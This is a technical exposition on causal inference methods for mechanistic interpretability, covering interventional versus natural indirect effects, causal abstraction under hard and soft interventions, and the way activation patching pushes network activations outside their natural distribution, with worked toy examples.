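Both methods change the estimand, the quantity an experiment is meant to estimate. The restricted policy for operations gives no information about the effect of shortening operations it leaves unchanged. Kennedy describes incremental effects as more descriptive than prescriptive. They show how marriage rates might respond to a general change in sentencing, but are less useful for deciding what to do in a particular case.

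Comparisons between treatments can also become harder to interpret. McClean and colleagues point out that an intervention aimed at one treatment may change who receives the others. A difference between two such interventions can then reflect outcomes under treatments outside the intended comparison.

Koo and colleagues keep the original policy and accept a less precise answer. They assume that the mean outcome changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two treatment values. If the policy produces a value at distance D from the nearest well-supported one, the mean outcome there can differ from the mean at that supported value by at most L × D. In their pesticide data, some mixtures appeared to protect against high blood pressure in pregnancy, but this conclusion no longer held even at modest values of L.

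Opposite effects can cancel in an average here too. If a treatment raises the outcome by 1 in half of a population and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the average treatment effect is zero. The effect of an incremental intervention is also zero if everyone has the same propensity score. But suppose the score is 0.5 in the half that benefits and 0.02 in the half that is harmed. Doubling the odds of treatment then raises its probability by 0.167 in the first half and by 0.019 in the second, so the mean outcome rises by (0.167 − 0.019)/2 ≈ 0.074. An incremental analysis can therefore detect some effects that the average treatment effect misses, but not all of them.

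### Natural and interventional indirect effects

Random draws have a different purpose in mediation analysis. For people, statisticians call the counterpart of the indirect effect in patching the natural indirect effect. Let M(1) be the value that the mediator takes in a given person with the treatment, M(0) its value in the same person without the treatment, and Y(1, m) the person's outcome with the treatment and the mediator set to m. Then

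natural indirect effect = average of [Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))].

Nobody can observe both M(1) and M(0) in the same person, so estimating this average requires an assumption about how two incompatible conditions are related. No experiment can check the assumption, and it generally fails if the treatment affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, gives an example from HIV treatment. The choice of drugs may affect whether the virus returns by changing how regularly patients take them. But drugs also differ in toxicity, which can affect both adherence and the return of the virus, even when the drugs are assigned at random.

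The randomised interventional indirect effect avoids the assumption by replacing each person's own mediator value with a random draw. Let G(1) be a draw from the values of M(1) among people with the same characteristics before treatment, and G(0) a draw from their values of M(0). Then

interventional indirect effect = average of [Y(1, G(1)) − Y(1, G(0))].

This quantity depends only on how the mediator is distributed in each group, so researchers can estimate it under weaker assumptions. They still need to measure the common causes of the mediator and the outcome, but these can include causes that the treatment affects.

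### Miles's objection

Miles argues that any measure of an indirect effect should be zero when no individual has one. He calls this the sharp null criterion. The natural indirect effect meets it because it is an average of individual effects, but the interventional version does not meet it.

A simple example for a network has the same structure as his counterexample. A researcher adds a concept to a set of prompts and studies a feature M, which is either 0 or 1. Half the prompts are type A and half are type B.

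| Type of prompt | M without the concept | M with the concept | Output | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0, whatever M is | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | Equal to M | 0 |

The concept changes M only in type A prompts, where the output ignores M. In type B prompts the output follows M, but the concept does not change M. The concept therefore has no effect through M on any prompt. Drawing M from the pooled prompts nevertheless gives a positive effect:

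1. Without the concept, M is 0 on every prompt. Every draw is 0, so the mean output is 0.
2. With the concept, M is 1 on half of the prompts, so a draw is 1 with probability 0.5.
3. On type A prompts the output stays at 0. On type B prompts it equals the draw, so its mean is 0.5.
4. The mean output over all prompts is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the interventional indirect effect is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25.

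The draws take the value 1 from type A prompts and insert it into type B prompts, which do not produce it themselves.

When M is either 0 or 1, a prompt's indirect effect is the change in M multiplied by the output's sensitivity to M. The natural effect is the average of these products, (1 × 0 + 0 × 1)/2 = 0. The interventional effect is the product of the averages, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Yu, Ge and Elwert (2024), in *When Do Natural Mediation Effects Differ from Their Randomized Interventional Analogues*, prove that for a randomised treatment and a binary mediator, the natural effect minus the interventional effect equals the covariance between the change in M and the sensitivity to M. That covariance is −0.25 here, and the two effects are equal when it is zero.

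By the same reasoning, a treatment may not work through a mediator even if it raises the mediator on average and the mediator raises the outcome on average. *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (2024) shows that the common inference from these two averages to a mechanism does not follow, because the two effects may occur in different people.

Miles also proves that the interventional effect can have the wrong sign. For example, suppose that M falls from 1 to 0 on 50 per cent of prompts, stays the same on 40 per cent and rises from 0 to 1 on 10 per cent. The output does not depend on M in the first group and equals M in the other two. The concept then raises the output through M on 10 per cent of prompts and never lowers it through M, so the natural effect is 0.1. But M falls by 0.4 on average and the output's average sensitivity to M is 0.5, so the interventional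 effect is −0.2.

Conditioning on the type of prompt removes the false effect of 0.25. If type A prompts receive only values from other type A prompts, M changes from 0 to 1 but the output stays the same. Type B prompts receive only zeros, so the effect is zero within each type.

This works only if the concept does not alter the label that identifies the type. In Miles's counterexample, an observed marker equals 1 for treated people of one type and untreated people of the other. Drawing within groups defined by the marker still mixes the two types. The false effect can then approach 0.5, twice the limit without conditioning. For a network, a researcher would therefore need to group prompts by a property that stays the same when the concept is added, which rules out an activation that responds to the concept.

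### How defenders reply

Miles quotes a 2017 defence by VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, two of the statisticians who developed these effects. They argued that an interventional effect would be non-zero without any natural effect only in "extremely unusual settings", where nobody has both a mediator that responds to the treatment and an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles answers that ruling this out takes a further assumption. Even if some people have both, the interventional effect can still have the wrong sign.

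Complete separation is probably rare, but the covariance formula implies that partial separation is enough to distort the result. Yu and colleagues found large differences and reversed signs in simulations with quite ordinary equations. They also analysed an American experiment that gave housing vouchers to families in poor neighbourhoods. The vouchers had an estimated total effect of 0.084 on a mental health score, but only 0.002 when random draws replaced each family's own mediator values. They describe these estimates as illustrative, and the confidence interval in their table for the difference between the two totals does not contain their estimate of that difference, so the example is weaker evidence than the formula.

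Another defence is that these effects answer a different but useful question. *Targeting mediating mechanisms of social disparities with an interventional effects framework* (2024), which studies the gender pay gap in western Germany, accepts that they may be meaningless as measures of mediation. They can still show how much a disparity might shrink if a policy changed the distribution of, say, working hours. *Semiparametric causal mediation analysis in cluster-randomized trials with post-treatment confounding* (2026) likewise presents them as a complement to natural effects. Miles agrees that they have this use.

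This defence is sound as long as researchers describe their results accordingly, but they often do not. *Interpretational errors in statistical causal inference* (Sarvet, Stensrud and Wen, 2023) uses the term "identity slippage" for estimating one quantity and interpreting it as another. According to Yu and colleagues, the paper reviewed 16 applied studies of interventional effects, and all 16 contained statements that blurred the difference between interventional and natural effects.

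*Non-agency interventions for causal mediation in the presence of intermediate confounding* (Díaz, 2022) changes the measure instead. Its interventions alter the information that passes along a connection and leave the cause unchanged. Díaz compares them to discrimination studies in which researchers send employers identical CVs under different names, which changes the information the employer receives but not the applicant.

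Díaz tests a direct connection from a treatment to a mediator M by sending a randomly drawn treatment value along it. Each person's own mechanism then converts that value into a value of M. In the example with two types of prompt, the researcher would randomise whether the concept reaches the mechanism that computes M. Type B prompts would produce M = 0 either way, so the false effect would not appear. Díaz proves that his measures are zero whenever no causal influence runs through the path.

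### What changes when the subject is a network

The main reason for using interventional effects in studies of people does not apply to networks. A researcher can record M on the same prompt with and without the concept, then use patching to observe the outcome that no experiment on a person can show. This works even if the concept affects other activations that influence both M and the output, so the researcher can calculate the natural indirect effect exactly for every pair of prompts. Averaging over random draws discards this information, and a researcher who reports only the average, as after resample ablation, may repeat the error that Miles describes.

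A researcher also does not need positivity to compute an effect, because a network produces an output for any vector at a site. The restricted shift, the incremental intervention and the bounds of Koo and colleagues all compensate for missing outcomes, a problem that does not arise here.

Positivity still matters for interpreting the result. In the example with two types of prompt, setting M to 1 on a type B prompt changes the output from 0 to 1, which correctly shows what the later layers do with M = 1. But type B prompts never produce this value, with or without the concept, so the result would mislead someone trying to explain how the network ordinarily handles them, though it may still interest someone who wants to control the network.

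Restricting an experiment to values that can occur is not enough to answer Miles's objection. In his counterexample, the mediator also depends on chance, and people of either type can have either value. With equal numbers of each type and the remaining probability set to 0.9, the interventional effect is still 0.5 × 0.5 × (2 × 0.9 − 1) = 0.2, although no individual has an indirect effect. The inserted values are all possible for the people who receive them, but drawing them at random breaks the link between each person's treatment and their own mediator value.

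Whether a patch satisfies positivity also depends on what we count as "the given circumstances". If they include the full text "The key near the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" after layer 8 has only one possible value because the network is deterministic, so every patch that changes it violates positivity. An incremental intervention would change nothing, since every value has probability 0 or 1 and the formula leaves both unchanged. If we specify only that the prompt has the form "The … near the cabinet", with a singular or plural noun in the gap, the vectors from "key" and "keys" can both occur, so a patch that replaces one with the other now satisfies positivity.

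Neither description is always the right one. The broader description supports the claim that the inserted vector is ordinary for sentences of this form, but not that the vector ever occurs together with the other activations in the patched run.

Steering could be restricted in a similar way to modified treatment policies. A researcher would add the steering vector only where the resulting activation resembles those that the site produces on comparable prompts, and leave the activations on other prompts unchanged. The average effect would depend on how many prompts received the vector, just as the average reduction under the policy for operations was 10 minutes instead of 15. Checking each of the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 Small activation separately would not be enough because, as with the pesticides, values that are each ordinary can form a combination that the network never produces.

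## When does a simple causal model of a network survive soft interventions?

In the small causal model of the agreement example, the prompt determines a variable called Number, which determines the verb. Causal abstraction is the theory of when a small model like this correctly predicts the effects of interventions on a detailed one, such as a network with thousands of activations. Early versions cover only hard interventions. Extending them to soft interventions requires a stricter definition, under which the two models must also agree in states that the network never reaches by itself.

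### Intervening before or after translating

The theory relates a low-level model L (here the network) to a high-level model H (the small model) by two maps.

- The state map τ translates a state of L into a state of H. In the example, it reads the vector at "cabinet" as singular or plural. It reads the output as "are" if the logit difference is positive and as "is" if it is negative.
- The intervention map ω translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Overwriting the site with the vector from the "keys" prompt becomes "set Number to plural".

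A researcher can then predict the outcome of an intervention i by two routes. One is to intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state. The other is to translate the intervention first and run H. H is an abstraction of L if both routes give the same answer for every permitted intervention and every input:

τ(state of L under i) = state of H under ω(i).

The invented figures for the agreement example fail this test.

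| Prompt | Vector at the site | Logit difference | Network's verb | H's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys near the cabinet" | from "keys" | 3 | are | are |
| "The keys near the cabinet" | from "key" | 0.5 | are | is |
| "The key near the cabinet" | from "keys" | 2 | are | are |
| "The key near the cabinet" | from "key" | −2 | is | is |

In the second row, the singular vector lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0.5, but information that bypasses the site keeps "are" the more likely answer. The site has a large effect on both prompts, yet H is not an exact abstraction of the network.

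In earlier work, it was enough that some suitable ω existed. Beckers and Halpern, in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), removed this freedom by deriving ω from τ:

1. A hard intervention fixes some variables of L. Collect every state of L in which those variables have the fixed values, whatever values the others take.
2. Translate all these states with τ.
3. If the result is exactly the set of states in which certain variables of H have fixed values, ω maps the intervention to the one that fixes them. Otherwise ω is undefined, and H makes no prediction.

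Beckers and Halpern call an abstraction strong if every hard intervention on H has a counterpart in L. They consider this requirement too demanding for some applications. One of their examples does not meet it but becomes a useful abstraction if we exclude interventions on one low-level variable.

Allowing fewer interventions makes the test easier to pass and the result weaker. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) describes two high-level models that both pass with the same τ and the same limited set of interventions, although one lacks a causal link that the other has.

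### The same edit can be soft at one level and hard at another

Massidda and colleagues extend the theory to soft interventions with an example about even and odd numbers. The low-level model takes two whole numbers, E1 and E2, and multiplies them:

X1 = E1, X2 = E2, X3 = X1 × X2.

The state map τ replaces each number with true if it is even and false if it is odd. The high-level model has three true-or-false variables, and its rule is Y3 = Y1 OR Y2, because a product is even exactly when at least one factor is even.

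The soft intervention doubles X2, so that X2 = 2 × E2. Suppose the inputs are 3 and 5.

1. Without the intervention, L contains 3, 5 and 15, which τ translates as false, false, false.
2. With it, L contains 3, 10 and 30, which τ translates as false, true, true.
3. Doubling a whole number always gives an even number, so ω maps the edit to the hard intervention "Y2 is true". Under this intervention, H contains false, true, and "false or true", which is true. The two routes agree.

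X2 still responds to its cause, since 5 becomes 10 and 6 becomes 12. H retains only whether a number is even, and both results are even, so the response doesn't appear in H. Other soft edits to X2 have different counterparts in H. Tripling X2 never changes whether it is even, so the counterpart is no intervention. Adding 1 always switches X2 between even and odd, so the counterpart is a soft intervention that reverses Y2. Halving X2 and rounding down has no deterministic counterpart, because the even numbers 2 and 4 become 1, which is odd, and 2, which is even.

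A hard intervention on L can also become a soft one on H. In another of Massidda and colleagues' examples, L adds two bits and stores the result as a carry digit, X3, and a last digit, X4. H stores the sum as a single number, Y3 = 2 × X3 + X4. Fixing X4 at 1 is a hard intervention on L. In H, the sum of 0 and 0 becomes 1, the sum of 0 and 1 stays at 1, and the sum of 1 and 1 becomes 3. Y3 still depends on its causes through the carry digit, so the intervention on Y3 is soft.

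The same distinction applies to networks. Adding a plural steering vector is soft for the activation, but it would be hard for Number if the vector were large enough that τ mapped the result to plural on every prompt. Patching only one of several neurons that jointly carry a variable is hard for the neuron but may be soft for the variable. A theory limited to hard interventions cannot represent this second case, even though the researcher only overwrote a value.

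### Two descriptions of one edit

If H also permits soft interventions, τ may no longer determine ω. Massidda and colleagues first keep the old requirement that the two routes agree on every input. They prove that this leaves ω ambiguous if H permits two different soft interventions on the same variable that give it the same value on every input and use functions with the same set of possible outputs.

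Their example changes the second mechanism of L to X2 = E2 × (X1 + 1). If X1 is odd, X1 + 1 is even and so is X2, so X1 and X2 can never both be odd. A soft intervention then replaces the product in X3 with the sum X1 + X2. Two rules for Y3 are consistent with this intervention.

| X1 | X2 | X1 + X2 is even | Rule "Y1 equals Y2" | Rule "Y1 and Y2" | Some input produces this |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
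| even | even | true | true | true | yes |
| even | odd | false | false | false | yes |
| odd | even | false | false | false | yes |
| odd | odd | true | true | false | no |

The rules differ only in the last row, so a researcher who makes this edit and then varies only the inputs cannot tell which rule is correct.

Under Massidda and colleagues' stronger definition, L and H must agree in every state, including those that no input produces. The researcher starts from any state rather than running L from its inputs, applies each mechanism to that state once and compares the results with those of H. In the paper's check, both inputs and all three variables are 1. The altered mechanism for X3 gives 1 + 1 = 2, which is even. "Y1 equals Y2" correctly gives true, while "Y1 and Y2" gives false, which rules it out.

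They prove that this requirement always makes ω unique. When each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables, they also give a formula for the high-level counterpart of a low-level edit. A researcher takes the values of the variable's causes in H, chooses any low-level values that translate to them, applies the altered low-level mechanism and translates the result back. With this formula, a researcher who has τ doesn't need to search for ω.

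The drawback of the stronger definition is that H can fail in states that never occur. In this example, the original product X1 × X2 is even on every input, because at least one factor always is. A high-level model in which Y3 is always true, with no links from Y1 or Y2, is therefore right about every ordinary run. It still fails the stronger definition, because two odd numbers would have an odd product. That result is correct if the claim is about how X3 responds to its causes, but too strict if the claim is only about ordinary inputs. In a network, almost all combinations of activations are states that no prompt produces.

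Hard interventions can reach such states too. Setting X2 to 1 cuts its link to X1, so both numbers can be odd, and the always-true model fails. Massidda and colleagues state that their definition and the old one are equivalent when all interventions are hard, but in their appendix they prove only that the new definition implies the old one. The converse needs a sufficiently rich set of hard interventions. For example, if the researcher may change only the inputs, the always-true model satisfies the old definition but not the new one.

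### When a subspace counts as a variable

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons, so researchers often change coordinates before looking for a variable. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, a model computes "x1 and x2" from two bits but stores the bits as two numbers, Y1 and Y2, after rotating them by 20 degrees. The pair (1, 0) becomes (0.94, −0.34), and (1, 1) becomes (1.28, 0.60). If a researcher copies only Y1 from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 0), the stored pair becomes (1.28, 0), which corresponds to a first bit of 1.20 and a second bit of 0.44. Rotating the coordinates back gives two variables that each hold one bit, so the researcher can set either without disturbing the other.

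Geiger and colleagues call such a change of coordinates a bijective translation, because it loses no information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that an abstraction of a network carries over to the network in new coordinates. Single neurons have no special status once a researcher permits translation.

Only some families of edits to a subspace amount to setting a variable. Geiger and colleagues require such a family to have the two properties of hard interventions: edits to different variables give the same result in any order, and the last edit to a variable overrides earlier ones. They call a set of edits with this structure an intervention algebra and prove that it corresponds to the hard interventions on some set of variables.

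Soft interventions that replace a mechanism outright have both properties. The corresponding variables are unusual because their values are functions. In the multiplication example, the variable for X2's mechanism could take the value "double the input" or "triple the input", and choosing the second after the first replaces it.

Edits that modify the existing mechanism can fail the second property. Negating a mechanism twice restores the original, but if the last edit overrode earlier ones, two negations would have the same result as one. Because the outcome depends on how many edits came before, "negated" is not a value the variable can hold.

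Swaps in a subspace have both properties, so tests that use them can support the claim that the subspace holds a variable. Steering lacks the second property, so tests that use only steering support the weaker claim that moving the activation in some direction changes the output.

### Degrees of agreement

Exact abstraction either holds or fails, and one mismatch is enough to make it fail. Geiger and colleagues define a graded version, approximate abstraction, which requires three choices:

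- a similarity measure, which compares the states of H that the two routes give,
- a probability distribution over the interventions,
- a statistic, such as the mean, which turns the comparisons into one number.

In one of their examples, L adds whole numbers and H adds only multiples of 10. Suppose τ rounds every number down to a multiple of 10. The sum of 24 and 38 is 62, which rounds to 60, but rounding first gives 20 + 30 = 50. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more. This happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of last digits, so if all pairs are equally likely, the mean error is 4.5.

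Interchange intervention accuracy is a special case in which the similarity is 1 if the network and H give the same output and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. For the same network and H, the accuracy depends on how the researcher weights the four rows of the agreement table. It is 3/4 with equal weights and 1/2 if the researcher counts only the two rows in which the vector comes from the other prompt. It is 1 if the researcher counts only the two unaltered runs, but then the test no longer involves any intervention.

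Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern use the largest error instead of the mean in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019). In the rounding example, the largest error is 10. This version needs no probability distribution, and its bound applies to every mixture of the permitted interventions. But a maximum is much harder to estimate by sampling than a mean, because the worst pair of prompts may be untested. And if similarity can only be 0 or 1, a single failure in a million trials gives the worst possible score.

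Neither version extends to interventions that ω does not cover. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand for the hierarchical equality task, which is to decide whether the shapes match in both of two pairs or in neither. Three shapes give 81 inputs, 6,561 combinations of a base and one source, and 531,441 of a base and two sources. A simple algorithm that compares the shapes within each pair and then compares the two results agreed with the network on every intervention.

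Even this exhaustive test covers only values that some input produces. In interchange tests, τ assigns an activation the value that H has on the input that produced it, and leaves all other activations without a value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) point out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that exact transformations in general can include interventions outside this range. A steering vector that produces a new activation has no translation until the researcher extends τ, and the interchange results don't determine how to extend it.

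### Can any algorithm fit any network?

In distributed alignment search (DAS), researchers train a rotation of activation space until swaps in a chosen subspace produce the outputs that H predicts. The definition of abstraction does not limit translations to rotations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if any invertible map is acceptable, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

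- The set of inputs is countable, as the set of all texts is.
- Different inputs give different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task, so it gives the same answers as the algorithm.

The theorem covers only interventions whose values come from inputs, either directly or through other interventions of this kind. Roughly, it holds because every input produces a distinct activation, so a flexible map can identify the input from the activation and put the algorithm's value for that input in a separate coordinate. When a swap creates a new combination of coordinates, the map can send it to an activation that leads to the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the map performs.

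Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using invertible neural networks. On hierarchical equality, they reached over 80 per cent interchange intervention accuracy in a network with random weights. They then tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model has to name the recipient. At every size, they found near-perfect maps for models with random weights, which cannot do the task. The theorem does not cover these results, because such networks violate its last assumption. Rotations came close to perfect accuracy only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy during training roughly followed the model's performance on the task.

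The flexible maps did not always succeed. On the equality task, accuracy stayed around 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first object and computes the answer from it. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps. More importantly, accuracy was low when the test sentences contained names absent from the training sentences. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, and stress that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn such a map from limited data.

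Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition, physical systems implement computations far too easily. Geiger and his colleagues hold that a network does implement any algorithm that matches it under some translation, but that this may explain very little.

One of their examples is a circuit for hierarchical equality. Its variable D1 records whether the first pair matches, and D2 computes the final answer directly from all four objects. No variable records whether the second pair matches, but a translation can define one as "D1 equals D2". Under that translation, the circuit implements the algorithm that compares each pair separately. Setting "the first pair matches" to true is a hard intervention on the algorithm, but it requires a soft intervention on the circuit, because a researcher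 has to fix D1 and also rewire D2 so that it depends only on the second pair.

They require more of an explanation than of an implementation. A good explanation should predict what the system does on inputs outside the original test, so the same variables should still work when, for example, arrows replace shapes. The failure on new names supports this requirement, since the maps that failed had scored well on familiar names. But the requirement does not specify which new inputs a researcher has to try. Restricting the maps to linear ones is not a complete safeguard either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear maps can pass by linking causally unrelated directions.

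Soft interventions could make the test harder to pass, because the theorem does not cover values that no input produces. A researcher could shift a translated coordinate slightly and check whether the output still follows the algorithm. The researcher would first have to decide what the algorithm predicts for the shifted value. A sufficiently flexible map could also be trained to fit the shifted values, so the test would be informative only if the researcher held some shifts out of training.

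### From hard tests to soft ones, and back

Suppose H gives the right output on every prompt for every vector forced into a site. Any soft or stochastic test at that site is a weighted set of hard interventions. H therefore gives the right output in every such test too, provided that the researcher uses τ to find the new value of the high-level variable in each run. This makes a separate soft test of the later layers unnecessary.

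The hard test does not guarantee that H can predict this new value. For example, if we halve X2, H cannot predict whether the new X2 is even from whether the old one was. The rule "Y1 or Y2" still correctly predicts whether the product is even once we know whether the new X2 is even.

Real tests cover only some vectors and prompts, and the score is rarely perfect. The weighting formula for interventions on one site then bounds the soft test's error rate. If the soft test gives no combination of prompt and vector more than k times the weight it had in the hard test, its error rate is at most k times the hard test's. With an interchange intervention accuracy of 95 per cent and k = 2, H can be wrong in at most 10 per cent of the soft trials. If the soft test concentrates on a twentieth of the combinations, k can be 20, and the resulting bound of 100 per cent is uninformative. There is no bound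 for vectors that the hard test never used.

A causal model that passes a soft test can still fail under hard interventions. In the agreement example, a rule could insert the plural vector into the singular prompt and leave the plural prompt unchanged. This rule is soft, and H predicts the verb correctly on both prompts. But the rule never puts the singular vector into the plural prompt, the only combination where H fails.

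A hard test can miss an error in the same way. The high-level model in which the product is always even passes the hard intervention that sets X2 to 4 but fails the soft intervention that adds 1 to X2, because X1 and X2 can then both be odd.

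## Do patches put a network into states it never reaches by itself?

Interventions can create states that no input produces, as when two numbers in the multiplication example both became odd. Interventions on language models usually do this. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares altered activations with the natural distribution, meaning the activations that a network produces on ordinary inputs, and calls the departure from it divergence. Whether divergence undermines a result depends on what later layers do with the altered state and on what the researcher claims.

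### Why swapping coordinates causes divergence

The simplest case is an activation of two numbers. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc with centre c and radius r. A researcher replaces the first coordinate of a base activation c + v with the first coordinate of a source activation c + u.

1. The patched activation has the source's first coordinate and the base's second, so it is c + (u₁, v₂).
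2. Its distance from the centre is √(u₁² + v₂²).
3. Let u = (r, 0) and v = (0, r). Both original activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched one lies at a distance of √(r² + r²) = √2 × r, about 1.41 times the radius.

Grant and colleagues also prove that coordinate swaps can leave a set of activations unless the set contains every combination of the values that its coordinates take. We can build any such combination by starting from an activation with the right first coordinate and patching in each remaining coordinate from an activation that has the right value. If no swap leaves the set, the finished combination must belong to it. Among convex sets, which contain the whole line segment between any two of their points, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Grant and colleagues write in the main text that every other shape fails, but their proof allows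 some non-convex exceptions, such as the four corners of a square.

In both the box and the four corners, the value of one coordinate does not limit the values of the others. This is unlikely in a trained network, where many neurons respond to overlapping features of the text. But the theorem does not establish how often swaps diverge. For example, a swap between two activations near the centre of the disc gives a patched activation that is still inside it.

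### A natural vector in an unnatural place

Patching a whole activation may still put the network into a state it never reaches by itself. The new vector comes from a real input, so its divergence at the site is zero, but it may never occur together with the other activations in the patched run.

The theorem about coordinate swaps explains why. In the agreement example, the vector at "cabinet" is one coordinate of the state that layers 9 to 12 receive, and the vectors at all the other positions together are another. Every swap would give a state the network can reach by itself only if every vector at "cabinet" could occur with every combination of vectors at the other positions. But the network normally computes both coordinates from the same text, so they do not vary independently.

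A researcher could remove this clash by copying the vectors at all positions from the source run. Layers 9 to 12 would then repeat the source run exactly, so the output would match the source's whatever the mechanism. To learn anything about one site, the researcher has to keep part of the base run, which creates the mixture and so violates positivity, as described earlier.

Measuring distances at the site does not reveal such clashes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) use pathways planted in language models to confirm that a patched vector can be close to natural ones even when the output depends on the wrong mechanism.

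### How far do common methods move activations?

Grant and colleagues measured divergence at the site for three methods:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two average activations, as steering does. They applied it in every layer of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using 100 contexts and four token positions.
- A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features and then rebuilds the activation from them. They compared 2,000 rebuilt vectors from layer 25 of the same model with natural ones.
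- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search that also learns how large the subspace should be. They compared 1,000 patched vectors from a language model with 7 billion parameters with natural ones.

Their main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one cloud must move to match another cloud. As a baseline, they measured this distance between two sets of natural activations, one of which contained the vectors that the altered ones were supposed to imitate. Divergence exceeded the baseline for all three methods. They plot these distances without printing the values, and they stress that the result shows only that divergence occurs, not that the methods are invalid.

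*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures how far activations rebuilt by sparse autoencoders are from natural ones, using the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and the spread of two sets of points. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, rebuilt activations were 6.91 from natural ones, while two natural samples were 2.60 apart. In a 1-billion-parameter model, the distances were 1.99 and 0.22. A sparse autoencoder is meant to return the activation unchanged, so this divergence exists before a researcher edits any feature.

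Some interventions keep activations much closer to natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) is unusual in reporting the size of its edits. In Gemma 3, activations altered by steering, patching or adding noise had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were 0.91 to 1.10 times as long. For most pairs of natural activations, the similarity was between 0.997 and 1 and the ratio of lengths was between 0.90 and 1.11. The paper concludes that its edits stayed well within the natural range, but a similarity just above 0.99 would be below that range. These measures are also insensitive, because natural activations with quite different content are almost parallel. Better evidence comes from a control in which edits at other token positions moved the activations about as far but did not have the same effect, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

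### Harmless divergence

An altered activation can be unnatural in a respect that later computation ignores. Let W be the matrix by which the network next multiplies an activation h. The null-space of W is the set of vectors that W turns into zero:

N(W) = {v : Wv = 0}.

Adding such a vector changes nothing, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend the definition to any later computation ψ and any set X of activations:

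N(ψ, X) = {v : ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X}.

If ψ is everything from the site to the output, divergence in this set can't affect the behaviour under study.

Divergence can also be harmless because later layers use only part of the information in a variable. Suppose an activation stores two numbers, a and b, that rise and fall together. On one input both are 1, and on another both are 3. The later layers use only the sign of b. Patching b from the first input into the second gives a = 3 and b = 1, a pair that never occurs naturally, but b is still positive, so the output stays the same.

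### Pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a route through the network that ordinary inputs never use. They construct a small network with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units. Each unit outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
- unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The average for class A minus the average for class B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and the researcher adds this difference to each class B activation.

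| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First of class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second of class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First of class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second of class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First of class B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second of class B, altered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

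The edit changes both class B activations to class A, as intended. The first change depends entirely on unit 3, which is inactive on every natural activation. The second uses unit 1, which also responds to one of the natural class A activations. A researcher who looks only at the class would count both changes as equal successes.

As a check, the paper moves the altered activation to the nearest mixture of natural class A activations. The first success then disappears, which the paper takes as confirmation that divergence caused it. But the second success also disappears, although it used an ordinary unit, because the same step moves both altered activations to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which has a score of 0. The network does not classify this point as class A, even though it lies halfway between two natural class A activations. Losing an effect after such a projection is therefore weak evidence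 of a hidden pathway.

Divergence can also have effects that appear only in some contexts, which Grant and colleagues call dormant behavioural changes. They extend the network with a third class, C, and a number t that represents the context. The new scores are:

- A: unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5 × unit 3
- B: 0.25
- C: unit 3 + t − 1

The network gives the answer with the highest score, and A wins a tie with B. For the first altered activation, A and B both score 0.25 and C scores t − 0.5. With t = 0 the network answers A, so the edit seems to work, but with t = 1 it answers C. No natural activation leads to C at t = 1, because unit 3 is silent in natural activations and t would have to exceed 1.25 for C to win. A researcher can look for such changes by testing an edit in more contexts, but cannot test every context.

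### Harm depends on the claim

Whether a divergence matters depends on the claim. In the table, "adding this difference turns B into A" is true of both activations, and that may be enough for someone who wants to control the network. But "the network normally distinguishes A from B by this route" is false of the first activation. Adding a vector in the null-space of W doesn't change the result of the multiplication, but it does change what single neurons contribute to that result, so it would mislead a researcher who makes claims about those neurons. Divergence is sometimes necessary, because a researcher can only test whether a direction affects the network by changing the activation along it.

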